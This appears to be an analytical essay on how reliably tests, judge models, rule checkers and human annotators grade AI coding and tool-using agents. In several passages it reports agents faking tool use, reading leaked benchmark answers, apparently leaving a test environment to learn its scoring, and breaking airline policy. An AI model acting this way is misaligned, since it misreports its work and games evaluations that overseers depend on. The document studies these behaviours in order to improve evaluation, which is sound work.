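In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experts had screened. GPT-5 wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests didn't run. It then wrote subtly wrong patches that passed, and more tests to catch them. Of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

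Stronger tests can also be too strict. In 53 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the original fix, and the researchers corrected those tests by hand. Excluding those tasks, 1,683 patches still failed. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one task, the agent had to change how a program passes a database password to another program, and 25 patches failed because they didn't handle passwords that aren't text, a case the paper's summary of the request doesn't mention.

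Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 12.75% of an agent's patches were wrong but passed, and another in which 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, decline to combine such figures because the studies used different agents and different standards of correctness. They also warn against treating the developers' original fix as the standard, since 45 of 177 correct patches in one study differed from it.

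OpenAI looked for tests that reject correct solutions in 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to show type information in a diagram, but its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the request. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those requested. One request described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

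OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of all 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose may contain more. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read the request and tests for every task. Both models judged the tests too strict in 23% of tasks. On tasks with known labels, the pair had caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

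They then had Claude loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested fix, and 61% passed. This is an upper limit on the share that were correct, since looser tests also let through more wrong patches. When the researchers made Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

The table combines the two studies' results to give a rough estimate of the tests' errors on 1,000 patches from top agents. The estimate depends on both sets of revised verdicts being correct and on the two leaderboards being comparable, as their similar average scores suggest.

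| | Tests pass the patch | Tests fail the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patch is right** | 590 | 89 | 679 |
| **Patch is wrong** | 146 | 175 | 321 |
| **Total** | 736 | 264 | 1,000 |

The reported success rate of 74% is fairly close to the corrected 68% because false passes and false fails partly cancel, as they did for the strict judge. But the false pass rate is 146 / 321, or 45%, and the false fail rate is 13%. Even if half of the 146 patches were right, the false pass rate would be about 29%. Premise 4 therefore looks much weaker for these tests than for OSWorld's scripts.

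Tests that require unstated details also favour models that learned those details in training. SWE-bench uses public code, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the request didn't state, and in its reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes. This biases the results towards some agents, even though the testing program has no information about who wrote a patch.

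OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the request specified one space, but the hidden test required two. In 9.4% of tasks, human reviewers most often blamed tests that let incomplete fixes pass, so this benchmark too can both reject correct fixes and accept incomplete ones.

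### Which tasks suit a program, and what the check costs

A program can check an outcome if the outcome leaves a record the program can read and someone can specify in advance which results are right. Bookings, refunds, file changes, settings and short factual answers usually meet both conditions. So does code, if the request specifies the behaviour that the tests require. A program can also measure performance where there is no single right answer. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve scientific prediction models, which are scored on data the agents never saw. Even so, an auditing agent checks each run for cheating.

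Research reports, presentations and replies to upset customers are harder to check by program because good versions can differ in many ways. A program can confirm that a report exists and has the right format, but not that its argument is sound. OpenAI uses trained reviewers for professional work of this kind in its GDPval benchmark, although it calls the approach resource-intensive. Even when a program can easily check the final state, an agent can reach the correct state after skipping an eligibility check.

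Making a check trustworthy takes much more work than running it. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, for a total of about 5,100 reviews. *RoboBugBench* (2026) puts the number of annotators at 93. OpenAI kept 500 tasks, many of which later turned out to be flawed. The audit of 138 tasks took at least 828 more reviews. For SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks.

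Language models have made some of this work cheaper. Yu and colleagues spent $4.98 for each task whose tests they strengthened, compared with $80 for an earlier method, but they also inspected all 500 tasks by hand. Aggarwal and Hu flagged overly strict tests with one call per task to each of two models. Models also make mistakes in such audits, and GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the fair tasks.

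Checks also need maintenance. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered one agent's measured success rate on that section by 28 points. Developers can avoid this by using a frozen copy of a website, but not when the task is to find current information. Dong and colleagues recommend dating such tasks and their answers, and replaying a sample of tasks before release to confirm that an agent can still complete them.

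Training multiplies the work, because it can require thousands of tasks and each OSWorld-style task needs its own script. Cui and colleagues therefore used their judge to reward an agent on about 6,000 generated tasks. Wei and colleagues also used a model to verify generated runs, and people who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 87.

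## What a correct outcome leaves unseen, and rules that check the steps

Even if a program never misreads the final state, grading only that state can pass an agent that skipped a required check or gamed the test. It also gives every failed run a zero, no matter where the run failed. These are three reasons to doubt the fifth premise of the argument for verifiable outcomes, which is that grading the final state is enough.

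### Right results by the wrong route

The refund without an eligibility check was a planted fault, but agents make similar mistakes on their own. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, in which Rabinovich and colleagues found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the airline's policy even when the final state was correct.

One remedy is to change the tools. If the payment tool in Mohammadi's support desk required an eligibility check before paying, skipping that step would block the refund, and grading the outcome would reveal the failure. This is harder for a rule such as obtaining the customer's explicit consent, because a payment tool doesn't normally have access to the conversation. Tests for code have a similar limit, since a patch can pass all of them and still be too hard to maintain for a project to accept.

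Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* that evaluations of agents in fields such as medicine and finance must cover the process as well as the outcome. Their examples include an agent that recalls a fact from its training instead of looking it up, and one that answers from a paper's abstract without opening the paper. Either agent may answer correctly on one task and wrongly on the next. A correct answer also gives users unwarranted confidence in the method behind it, and when an answer is wrong, checking only the outcome doesn't show which step failed.

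They propose that each benchmark task should come with a compliance checklist, a set of yes-or-no questions about the steps, which a judge model answers from the full record. One of their tasks asks how many points the drivers older than 28 scored in a particular Formula One race. The agent has to identify the race from a remark that a driver made during the previous one. The checklist has 12 questions, such as whether the agent looked up the 2012 race calendar and whether it used code to add up the points. Some questions carry more weight than others. Three agents attempted the task:

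- GPT-4.1 scored 84 out of 100 for compliance and gave the right answer. It lost points for adding up the total without code.
- GPT-4.1 mini scored 97 but gave the wrong answer, because it made a mistake in working out which drivers to count.
- o3-mini scored 25 and also gave the wrong answer. It skipped the calendar, made up which race came next and pretended to run code.

An outcome check gives the last two agents the same grade, although one researched carefully and made a single mistake, while the other fabricated most of its research. But the careful agent was still wrong, so a compliance score can't replace an outcome check. The deduction for GPT-4.1 also shows that checklists penalise even harmless departures from the recommended route. Gritta and colleagues let experts in each field decide which departures matter. Their study is a feasibility test with 20 tasks and models from 2025.

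### Results reached by gaming the test

An outcome check also can't distinguish an agent that worked out the answer from one that found it. Gritta and colleagues wrote five new tasks because they noticed that some agents retrieved leaked answers to GAIA, a public set of research questions, instead of doing the research. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had left the company's test environment the month before, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Wang and colleagues expect stronger agents to be better at reaching correct outcomes by undesirable means, and give this as a reason to grade the process.

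Developers can prevent some of this by isolating the test. For example, an agent can't overwrite SWE-Lancer's test files without permission to change them. If isolation fails, the record will contain the command that changed the test or the visit to the page with the answers. A program can search the record for tricks that someone has anticipated. Gritta and colleagues, for example, suggest checking that every web address the agent used is on an approved list. A reader has to recognise any tricks that nobody anticipated.

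Agents can game process grades too, as the accidental penalty in Google's training run showed. Tool calls are harder to disguise than written reasoning, as long as the agent can't alter the log.

### Failed runs that got different distances

Wang and colleagues divided the tasks in OSWorld-Pro into subgoals to tell early failures from late ones. They report that Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld, which checks only the end state.

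The difference doesn't measure what OSWorld's checks miss, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks. The average OSWorld-Pro task has 9.2 subgoals and needs 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 applications in OSWorld. The graders also differ, since OSWorld-Pro uses a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge which subgoals an agent has completed. Isolating the effect of the grading method would require grading the same runs both ways.

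The 75.7% is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, so a run that misses one subgoal counts the same as a run that misses nine. The share of individual subgoals completed does measure partial progress.

| Agent | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
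| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 78.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% |

Gemini's task completion rate was about 4 points higher than Qwen's, but its subgoal completion rate was 10 points lower, so its failed runs must have broken down earlier. If the failed tasks had about as many subgoals as the others, Qwen completed roughly half of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Gemini about a fifth. Someone who needs finished work would still prefer Gemini, but someone choosing a model to improve might prefer Qwen because it often got partway through the tasks it failed.

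GPT-5.6 Sol's high share of subgoals should be read with more caution, because Sol was also the judge. Wang and colleagues are reassured that Sol ranked itself below four other agents, but that ranking covers whole tasks. On subgoals, the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places. They may have earned those places, but confirming it would require an independent standard.

Labels on individual steps also help developers find problems that an end-state check would not show. In MiniMax M3's runs, 78% of keyboard steps advanced a subgoal, but only 39% of clicks did. The other clicks often missed the button the model was aiming for. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps in a row on actions unrelated to the task.

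This gap is the easiest of the three to close without a judge. A program can inspect the state at several points during the run, as ToolSandbox does with its milestones, and give credit for each intermediate result.

### Eight rules for a refund

The debate usually sets judges that grade steps against programs that check outcomes, but a program can check the steps as well. Mohammadi wrote such a checker for the support desk. It goes through the record once, from the first step to the last, and applies eight rules:

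1. The agent may use an email address, order number, product code or refund amount only if it appeared in the request or in an earlier tool result.
2. It must look up an order before checking whether that order is eligible for a refund.
3. It may issue a refund only after an eligibility check that came back positive.
4. The refund must equal the authorised amount.
5. The order must belong to the customer whose identity the agent verified.
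6. The order must not have been refunded already.
7. The agent must send exactly one reply, as its last step.
8. The run must include a refund or an escalation, which means handing the case to a person.

To apply the first rule, the checker keeps a list of known values. It starts with the email address and order number in the request, and adds the values from every successful tool result. If the agent asks for the policy on a product whose code isn't on the list, it must have invented the code. The third rule catches the refund the agent issued without checking eligibility, even though the customer was entitled to the money.

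The checker caught all 50 faults of each of four types: invented products, skipped eligibility checks, wrong refund amounts and early stops. It missed all 50 repeated lookups because they use a genuine order number and none of the eight rules requires the agent to read the refund policy. It also missed all 50 invented promises because they appear in the text of the reply, which it doesn't check.

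The checker therefore found every loud fault but only 75 of the 175 silent ones. The larger judge that was given every step found more silent faults, mainly because it detected the repeated lookups, but it also missed most of the invented promises. The checker needs almost no computing time, whereas that judge took about 10 seconds per run.

The checker flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but this doesn't show that its false fail rate is low. The clean runs came from a script that Mohammadi had already tested against the same eight rules, so they could not have broken any. Estimating the false fail rate would require correct runs by agents that chose their own steps.

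### Forbidden writes in τ²-bench

Im compared a judge, a simple rule and an outcome check on the same runs. Agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini handled 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, for a total of 2,160 conversations, or episodes. Four graders then scored each episode:

- State-based scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the required actions with the expected ones.
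- A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls but sees neither the policy nor the expected result.
- A second judge uses the same model and also sees the policy.
- A rule compares two facts: whether the task called for a write, meaning a change to the database, and whether a write took place.

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded an episode twice, but it agreed with state-based scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that state-based scoring failed, and it failed only 17 that state-based scoring passed.

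These figures imply that the judge passed about 96% of all episodes, which explains much of its consistency. A grader that passed episodes at random at that rate would agree with itself about 90% of the time. Consistent verdicts are therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

Disagreement doesn't show which grader is wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand without seeing the graders' verdicts. For each episode, they judged separately whether the agent handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing data. The table shows how often each grader's verdict matched theirs, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. The last row shows what a grader would score by passing every episode.

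| Grader | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Pass everything | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

State-based scoring agreed best with people on whether the agent had handled the request and whether it should have changed data. In judging whether the agent had followed the policy, no grader did better than one that passes everything. This supports the objection to the fifth premise, since a correct final state was a poor indicator of compliance. However, the policy labels are uncertain, because the two annotators often disagreed before settling on a final label.

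People labelled 120 of the study's 2,160 episodes, and 11 of those 120 contained a forbidden write, such as cancelling a booking that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The judges passed 10 or 11 of the 11, depending on whether they saw the policy and the full conversation, while the rule caught them all. Im chose the 120 partly to cover different patterns of disagreement between graders, so 11 in 120 isn't an estimate of how common forbidden writes are.

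The rule's perfect score follows from the definition of a forbidden write. An episode counted as one if the annotators judged that the decision to change data was wrong and the agent had made a write in a task that called for none. The rule tests exactly this second condition, so it couldn't have missed any. State-based scoring also marked all 11 episodes as failures, because a forbidden write changes the database. These faults were therefore not silent, and they are evidence against the judges rather than against outcome checks.

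A harder test uses all 53 episodes in which the annotators marked the decision about changing data as wrong. The next table adds GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, and every judge in it was given the full conversation.

| Grader | Forbidden writes passed, out of 11 | Wrong decisions caught, out of 53 | Fully correct episodes failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
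| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| State-based scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The rule caught fewer than half of the wrong decisions. Most of those it missed were writes that the task called for but the agent made with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught more than the rule did but rejected 11 correct episodes. With the policy, it caught nearly all the wrong decisions but rejected 40 of the 55 correct episodes. Some of the rejected episodes may contain real mistakes, because the annotators had agreed to count an episode as compliant if its final state complied, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake.

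The rule also depends on information that a deployed service may not have. The benchmark lists the expected actions for every task, so the rule can check each write against that list. Im suggests that a service could specify the expected actions for each type of request. But whether an agent should cancel a booking also depends on the ticket and the timing. A service would need rules that test those conditions, more like Mohammadi's, which apply to every case without anyone first working out the right result for each customer.

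Im also tested checks that run before a write. GPT-4.1 mini compared each proposed write with the policy, and in the strictest version it could send the write back for correction and finally block it. This didn't significantly reduce forbidden writes, which occurred in 11.1% of episodes without the checks. In one retail episode, GPT-4.1 mini rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because it couldn't confirm the order's status. It received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status came at character 950. A rule that read the status field directly would have avoided this problem.

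### Valid work that rules reject

A rule can reject correct work if its author didn't foresee a legitimate way of doing the task. After the main experiment, Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule to catch the repeated lookups. It requires the agent to make the same calls as the clean script, in the same order. It caught all 50 repeated lookups and flagged no clean runs, as expected of a rule that copies the script used to produce the clean runs.

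Agents don't follow the script so closely. Of the 60 cases that a 14-billion-parameter model handled itself, the original checks passed 47. The ninth rule flagged 27 of those 47. In 10 of the 27, the agent made the required calls in order and only repeated a call, for example by escalating the same case twice. In the other 17, it escalated without checking eligibility. Whether that is a fault is debatable. The procedure requires the check before any money moves, and no money moved. But it also calls for escalation when the customer isn't eligible, which the agent hadn't established. So the 27 flags are not all false fails, but a developer would have to look at each one to tell which are.

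The program that scores plans in AgentJudgeBench has the same weakness. The person who reviewed its grades for Verma and colleagues accepted only 82.5% of those for parameter structure, mainly because the program penalizes harmless extra arguments. The program also marked down plans that used a differently named tool for the same purpose. Among task types, agreement was lowest, at 85%, for tasks with optional steps, where it is least clear what a correct plan must include.

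These figures could underestimate the program's accuracy, because Verma and colleagues used only hard tasks and deliberately chose many plans with imperfect scores, which are most open to dispute. Across the whole benchmark, extra arguments were the only problem in 0.83% of tool calls, and accepting them all would raise the average parameter score by about half a point. The figures could also be too high, because the reviewer saw the program's grade before deciding whether to agree, which may have made acceptance more likely. The reviewer accepted 97.5% of the grades for the order of calls, although the program marks down even harmless swaps.

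Whether a rule penalises harmless changes in the order of steps depends on how it is written. Mohammadi's ninth rule and the AgentJudgeBench program both compare the agent's work with one correct sequence, so they penalise any other sequence. Most of the original eight rules state only what must be true before an action, and leave the agent free to do the rest in any order. For the customer who asked whether a purchase was unusual, a rule could likewise require the agent to check both the timing and the amount before combining the results. It would accept the two checks in either order and still fail a plan that combined the results too early.

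## How reliable human checking is

Most of the error rates given so far for judges and programs come from comparing their verdicts with people's, so wrong human labels can make a grader look better or worse than it is. Researchers usually test human labels by having two people grade the same work separately and measuring how often they agree. In studies of agents, agreement ranges from nearly perfect to mediocre.

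### Close agreement in one study, moderate in another

For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues paired each annotator with a reviewer, who labelled the same run before seeing the annotator's labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.987 on which subgoal a step targeted, 0.940 on whether it completed the subgoal, 0.869 on progress and 0.847 on feasibility.

Rosset and colleagues hired outside annotators to grade the 106 runs on which they tested the Universal Verifier, and two people graded nearly every run. Before the annotators saw the verifier's scores or verdict, their agreement on the outcome had a kappa of 0.57. On process, kappa was 0.45 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.36 when the researchers converted each person's rubric score into a pass or fail.

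Rosset and colleagues conclude that grading process is inherently more subjective than grading outcomes. Their evidence is thin, since the annotators disagreed on the process verdict in 28 of 103 runs and on the outcome in 21. People agreed far more closely on Wang and colleagues' labels, all of which concern process.

One likely reason is that the two groups of annotators answered different questions. Wang and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers about a single step and gave rules for doubtful cases. For example, checking work that is already confirmed doesn't count as progress, and only the step that first achieves a subgoal completes it. The rules also guarantee some agreement, because two people who mark a subgoal as infeasible must both answer "no" on progress and completion. The researchers also dropped any task whose goal wasn't completely clear. Microsoft's annotators scored a whole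 run on a scale from 0 to 1, and their scores differed by 0.21 on average. Because the pass mark was 0.8, scores of 0.75 and 0.85 count as a disagreement.

Training may matter too. Microsoft's annotators practised on ten runs with known answers. Wang and colleagues' annotators had at least six months' experience of labelling computer-use agents and passed tests in English and Linux. If the reviewer disagreed with the labels on more than 5% of the steps, the annotator had to redo the work. The paper doesn't specify whether the kappas were calculated before or after such corrections. Kappas calculated afterwards would overstate how well two independent people agree.

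Neither study varied the question or the training, so both explanations for the gap between their results are conjecture. Other studies add a little evidence. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), pairs of experts labeled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people judged whether individual computer actions served the user's task. The table compares these studies with two in which experts judged whole runs.

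| Study | What people decided | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four questions about each step | Not given | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* | Whether an action is on task and, if not, what is wrong | Not given | 0.84 |
| Fan and colleagues | Whether a step is correct, neutral or wrong | 89.1% | 0.77 |
| Ma and colleagues | Whether the agent completed the task | 89.3% | 0.78 |
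| *AgentRewardBench* | Whether the run succeeded | 89.3% | About 0.78 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Whether the run achieved the user's goal | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Whether the agent worked well | 72.8% | 0.45 |

The kappa for *AgentRewardBench* is an estimate based on the share of successes in the final labels, and it covers only one agent on one of the five sources.

A single verdict on a whole run can evidently be reliable. Ma and colleagues' annotators were experts on tool-calling agents, and they worked from written criteria for completing each task and a list of the changes the agent had made to the database. Microsoft's annotators also worked from written criteria, but they had to decide whether a reasonable user would be satisfied, on tasks such as finding the cheapest car that met several conditions. The more definite question, better evidence and greater expertise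 in Ma and colleagues' study could each explain the difference in reliability.

The best evidence that the reliability of human checking depends on the question comes from studies that asked the same people several questions. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for tool-using agents, annotators scored runs on scales from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 49.6% of the time for how helpful a run was, but 91.5% of the time for how risky its tool calls were. These are raw percentages, so the second may be high partly because one score was very common. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs. They matched the benchmark's final labels about 85% of the time on the source of the risk and on the resulting harm, but only 67% of the time on how the agent had failed.

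### When one label dominates

Kappa can be low even when two graders usually agree. Ma and colleagues had a judge decide whether the simulated user in each of 100 runs had behaved plausibly. A person passed 90 of the users and the judge passed 79. They agreed on 77 runs, but two graders with those pass rates would agree 73% of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.14.

This effect lowered kappa in OSWorld-Pro, so it can't explain why agreement was higher there than in the Microsoft study. People marked the subgoal as feasible in 84.7% of cases, so chance agreement on feasibility was about 74%. To reach a kappa of 0.847, the two people must have agreed about 96% of the time. With more balanced labels, the same rate of disagreement would have given a higher kappa.

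In the Microsoft study, the annotators' agreement with each other on outcomes rose from 79.6% to 82.5% after they saw the verifier's output, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The published figures imply that they passed about 39% of the runs at first and about 25% afterwards. Because they marked more runs as failures, the agreement expected by chance rose from about 53% to 63%, which more than offset the increase in raw agreement.

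### What the labels cost

Annotators for OSWorld-Pro spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. With review, the 305 tasks took more than 5,000 person-hours, or over 16 hours per task. The average run had 55 steps, so each step took about 18 minutes of human work. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its most expensive setting, labelled the same runs for about $250.

Wang and colleagues first asked reviewers only to comment on the annotators' work. The reviewers were good at pointing out particular mistakes but found it hard to cover a whole run this way, so Wang and colleagues had them label each run from scratch, which took up some of the human time.

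Such labels also cover only the runs that people read. Wang and colleagues later tested 14 models on all 305 tasks. Labelling those runs at the same rate would have taken about 70,000 hours, so they used the judge instead.

### Errors in labels that researchers had accepted

Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 runs that *AgentRewardBench* records as successes. The runs were chosen at random from those in which the agent had stopped within its step limit. The expert disputed 8 of the 30. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

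Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 27%, but it is a share of the accepted runs. If the 27% held for all 312 recorded successes of this kind, and the annotators made no other errors, their false pass rate would be about 8% of the failed runs.

The 27% comes from only 30 runs, so the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The expert also applied Microsoft's definition of success, under which an unrequested side effect usually makes a run a failure, whereas *AgentRewardBench* records side effects separately. Some of the eight disputes may reflect this difference in standards. The expert reviewed only runs recorded as successes, so the check couldn't find successes that the original annotators had marked as failures.

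Even so, the result affects how to interpret tests of judges on this benchmark. The newer judges in Subramanian's study rejected between 35% and 65% of the recorded successes. If a quarter of those successes were really failures, many of the rejections could have been correct.

### When people see the judge's reasoning

Microsoft's outside annotators graded each run twice, first with the verifier's criteria but not its scores, then after reading its verdict and reasoning. In the second round, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements. Of these 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure, and 33 brought the annotator into agreement with the verifier. Agreement between the verifier and the human labels, measured by kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.63.

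Neither figure matches the 0.58 in the paper's main results, which also use the revised labels. According to the appendix, the 0.58 is an average over three runs of the verifier, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The 0.63 probably comes from the one run whose output the annotators saw.

One of the paper's main claims is that the verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. For outcomes, whether this holds depends on which labels are used. The paper compares the verifier's kappa of 0.58 with the annotators' 0.53 to 0.57. But on the first-round labels, made before anyone had seen the verifier's verdicts, its kappa with people was 0.39, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. For process, the claim holds on the first-round labels, with a kappa of 0.43 for the verifier and 0.36 to 0.45 for the annotators.

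Rosset and colleagues believe that the verifier helped people notice failures they had missed. One annotator's written comments support this with cases that anyone could check. In one, the user wanted the names of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps, and the agent found them but never included them in its reply. In another, the agent said a parcel pick-up point offered services that didn't appear in any screenshot. The annotator had assumed the services were right because they sounded normal.

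But Microsoft's annotators may also have deferred to the model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers were drawn towards a model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task, though experts might be less swayed. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns against letting people see a model's answer before they form their own opinion. Microsoft's annotators did form their own opinion first, which should have reduced the effect, but in the second round they read a detailed case for one verdict and none for the other.

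Nearly all the changes were towards failure, but that doesn't help to decide between these readings. The verifier judged about 91 of the 106 runs to be failures, so people who moved towards its verdict would nearly always move towards failure, whether or not it was right. The checkable cases show that some of the changes were corrections, but not how many.

An experiment could test whether annotators who change their minds after seeing a verdict are finding real errors or deferring to it. Annotators would first grade runs unaided. Some would then see a correct verdict with its reasoning, and others an incorrect verdict with equally detailed reasoning. The experiment would use runs with planted faults and their clean originals, so the right answers would be known. Annotators who use the reasoning to find real errors should change their minds mostly when the verdict is right, while those who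 defer would do so about as often when it is wrong. A third group would look at each run again without seeing a verdict, since some changes may come from the extra time alone.

The same doubt applies to the labels in *AgentProcessBench*. Fan and colleagues found in pilot studies that annotators were less consistent on complex tasks, so they gave the annotators official solutions and labels from three language models. The final human labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign of independent judgement. This rules out wholesale copying, but both annotators saw the same suggestions, which could have drawn them towards the same answers and raised their agreement. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by forbidding annotators to use language models and checking their work for repetitive patterns and suspicious timing.

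### Where to spend scarce human time

Blind double labelling, in which two people grade a sample without seeing each other's labels or a machine's verdict, gives an estimate of human error. If each person gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question with probability e, and their errors are independent, they disagree with probability

2e(1 − e)

Microsoft's annotators disagreed on 20.4% of outcomes. If their errors were independent, each would be wrong about 12% of the time, and even a perfect judge would agree with one of them only about 88% of the time. The error rate would be higher if they tended to make the same mistakes. Ma and colleagues' annotators disagreed on 10.7% of runs. If their errors were also independent, each would be wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of three labels, which Ma and colleagues used, would be wrong only about 1% of the time.

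Low agreement on the first 50 or 100 runs is a reason to rewrite the instructions before paying for more labels. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends that experts decide what information a good answer must contain, and that a model only check whether it is there. It also notes that annotators refine their standards as they work, so it makes sense to have them regrade a few early runs at the end.

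Random audits can catch errors in verdicts that everyone has accepted. They should cover failures as well as successes, and the auditor shouldn't know the original label. An audit of 100 accepted runs would have estimated the share of disputed successes in *AgentRewardBench* to within about 9 percentage points, compared with 15 for the audit of 30. A random sample can also be used to correct a judge's average score.

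People can also focus on runs where two graders disagree, as in the audit by Dong and colleagues, because at least one of the graders must be wrong. Checking these runs finds errors quickly, but it misses any that both graders make.

Suppose a checking program and a judge disagree on 150 of 1,000 runs. A developer could have people review all 150, plus a random 100 of the 850 where the two agree. If the reviewers find 5 grading errors in those 100, there are probably about 43 among the 850, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 95. A developer who reviewed only the disagreements would miss all of these errors.
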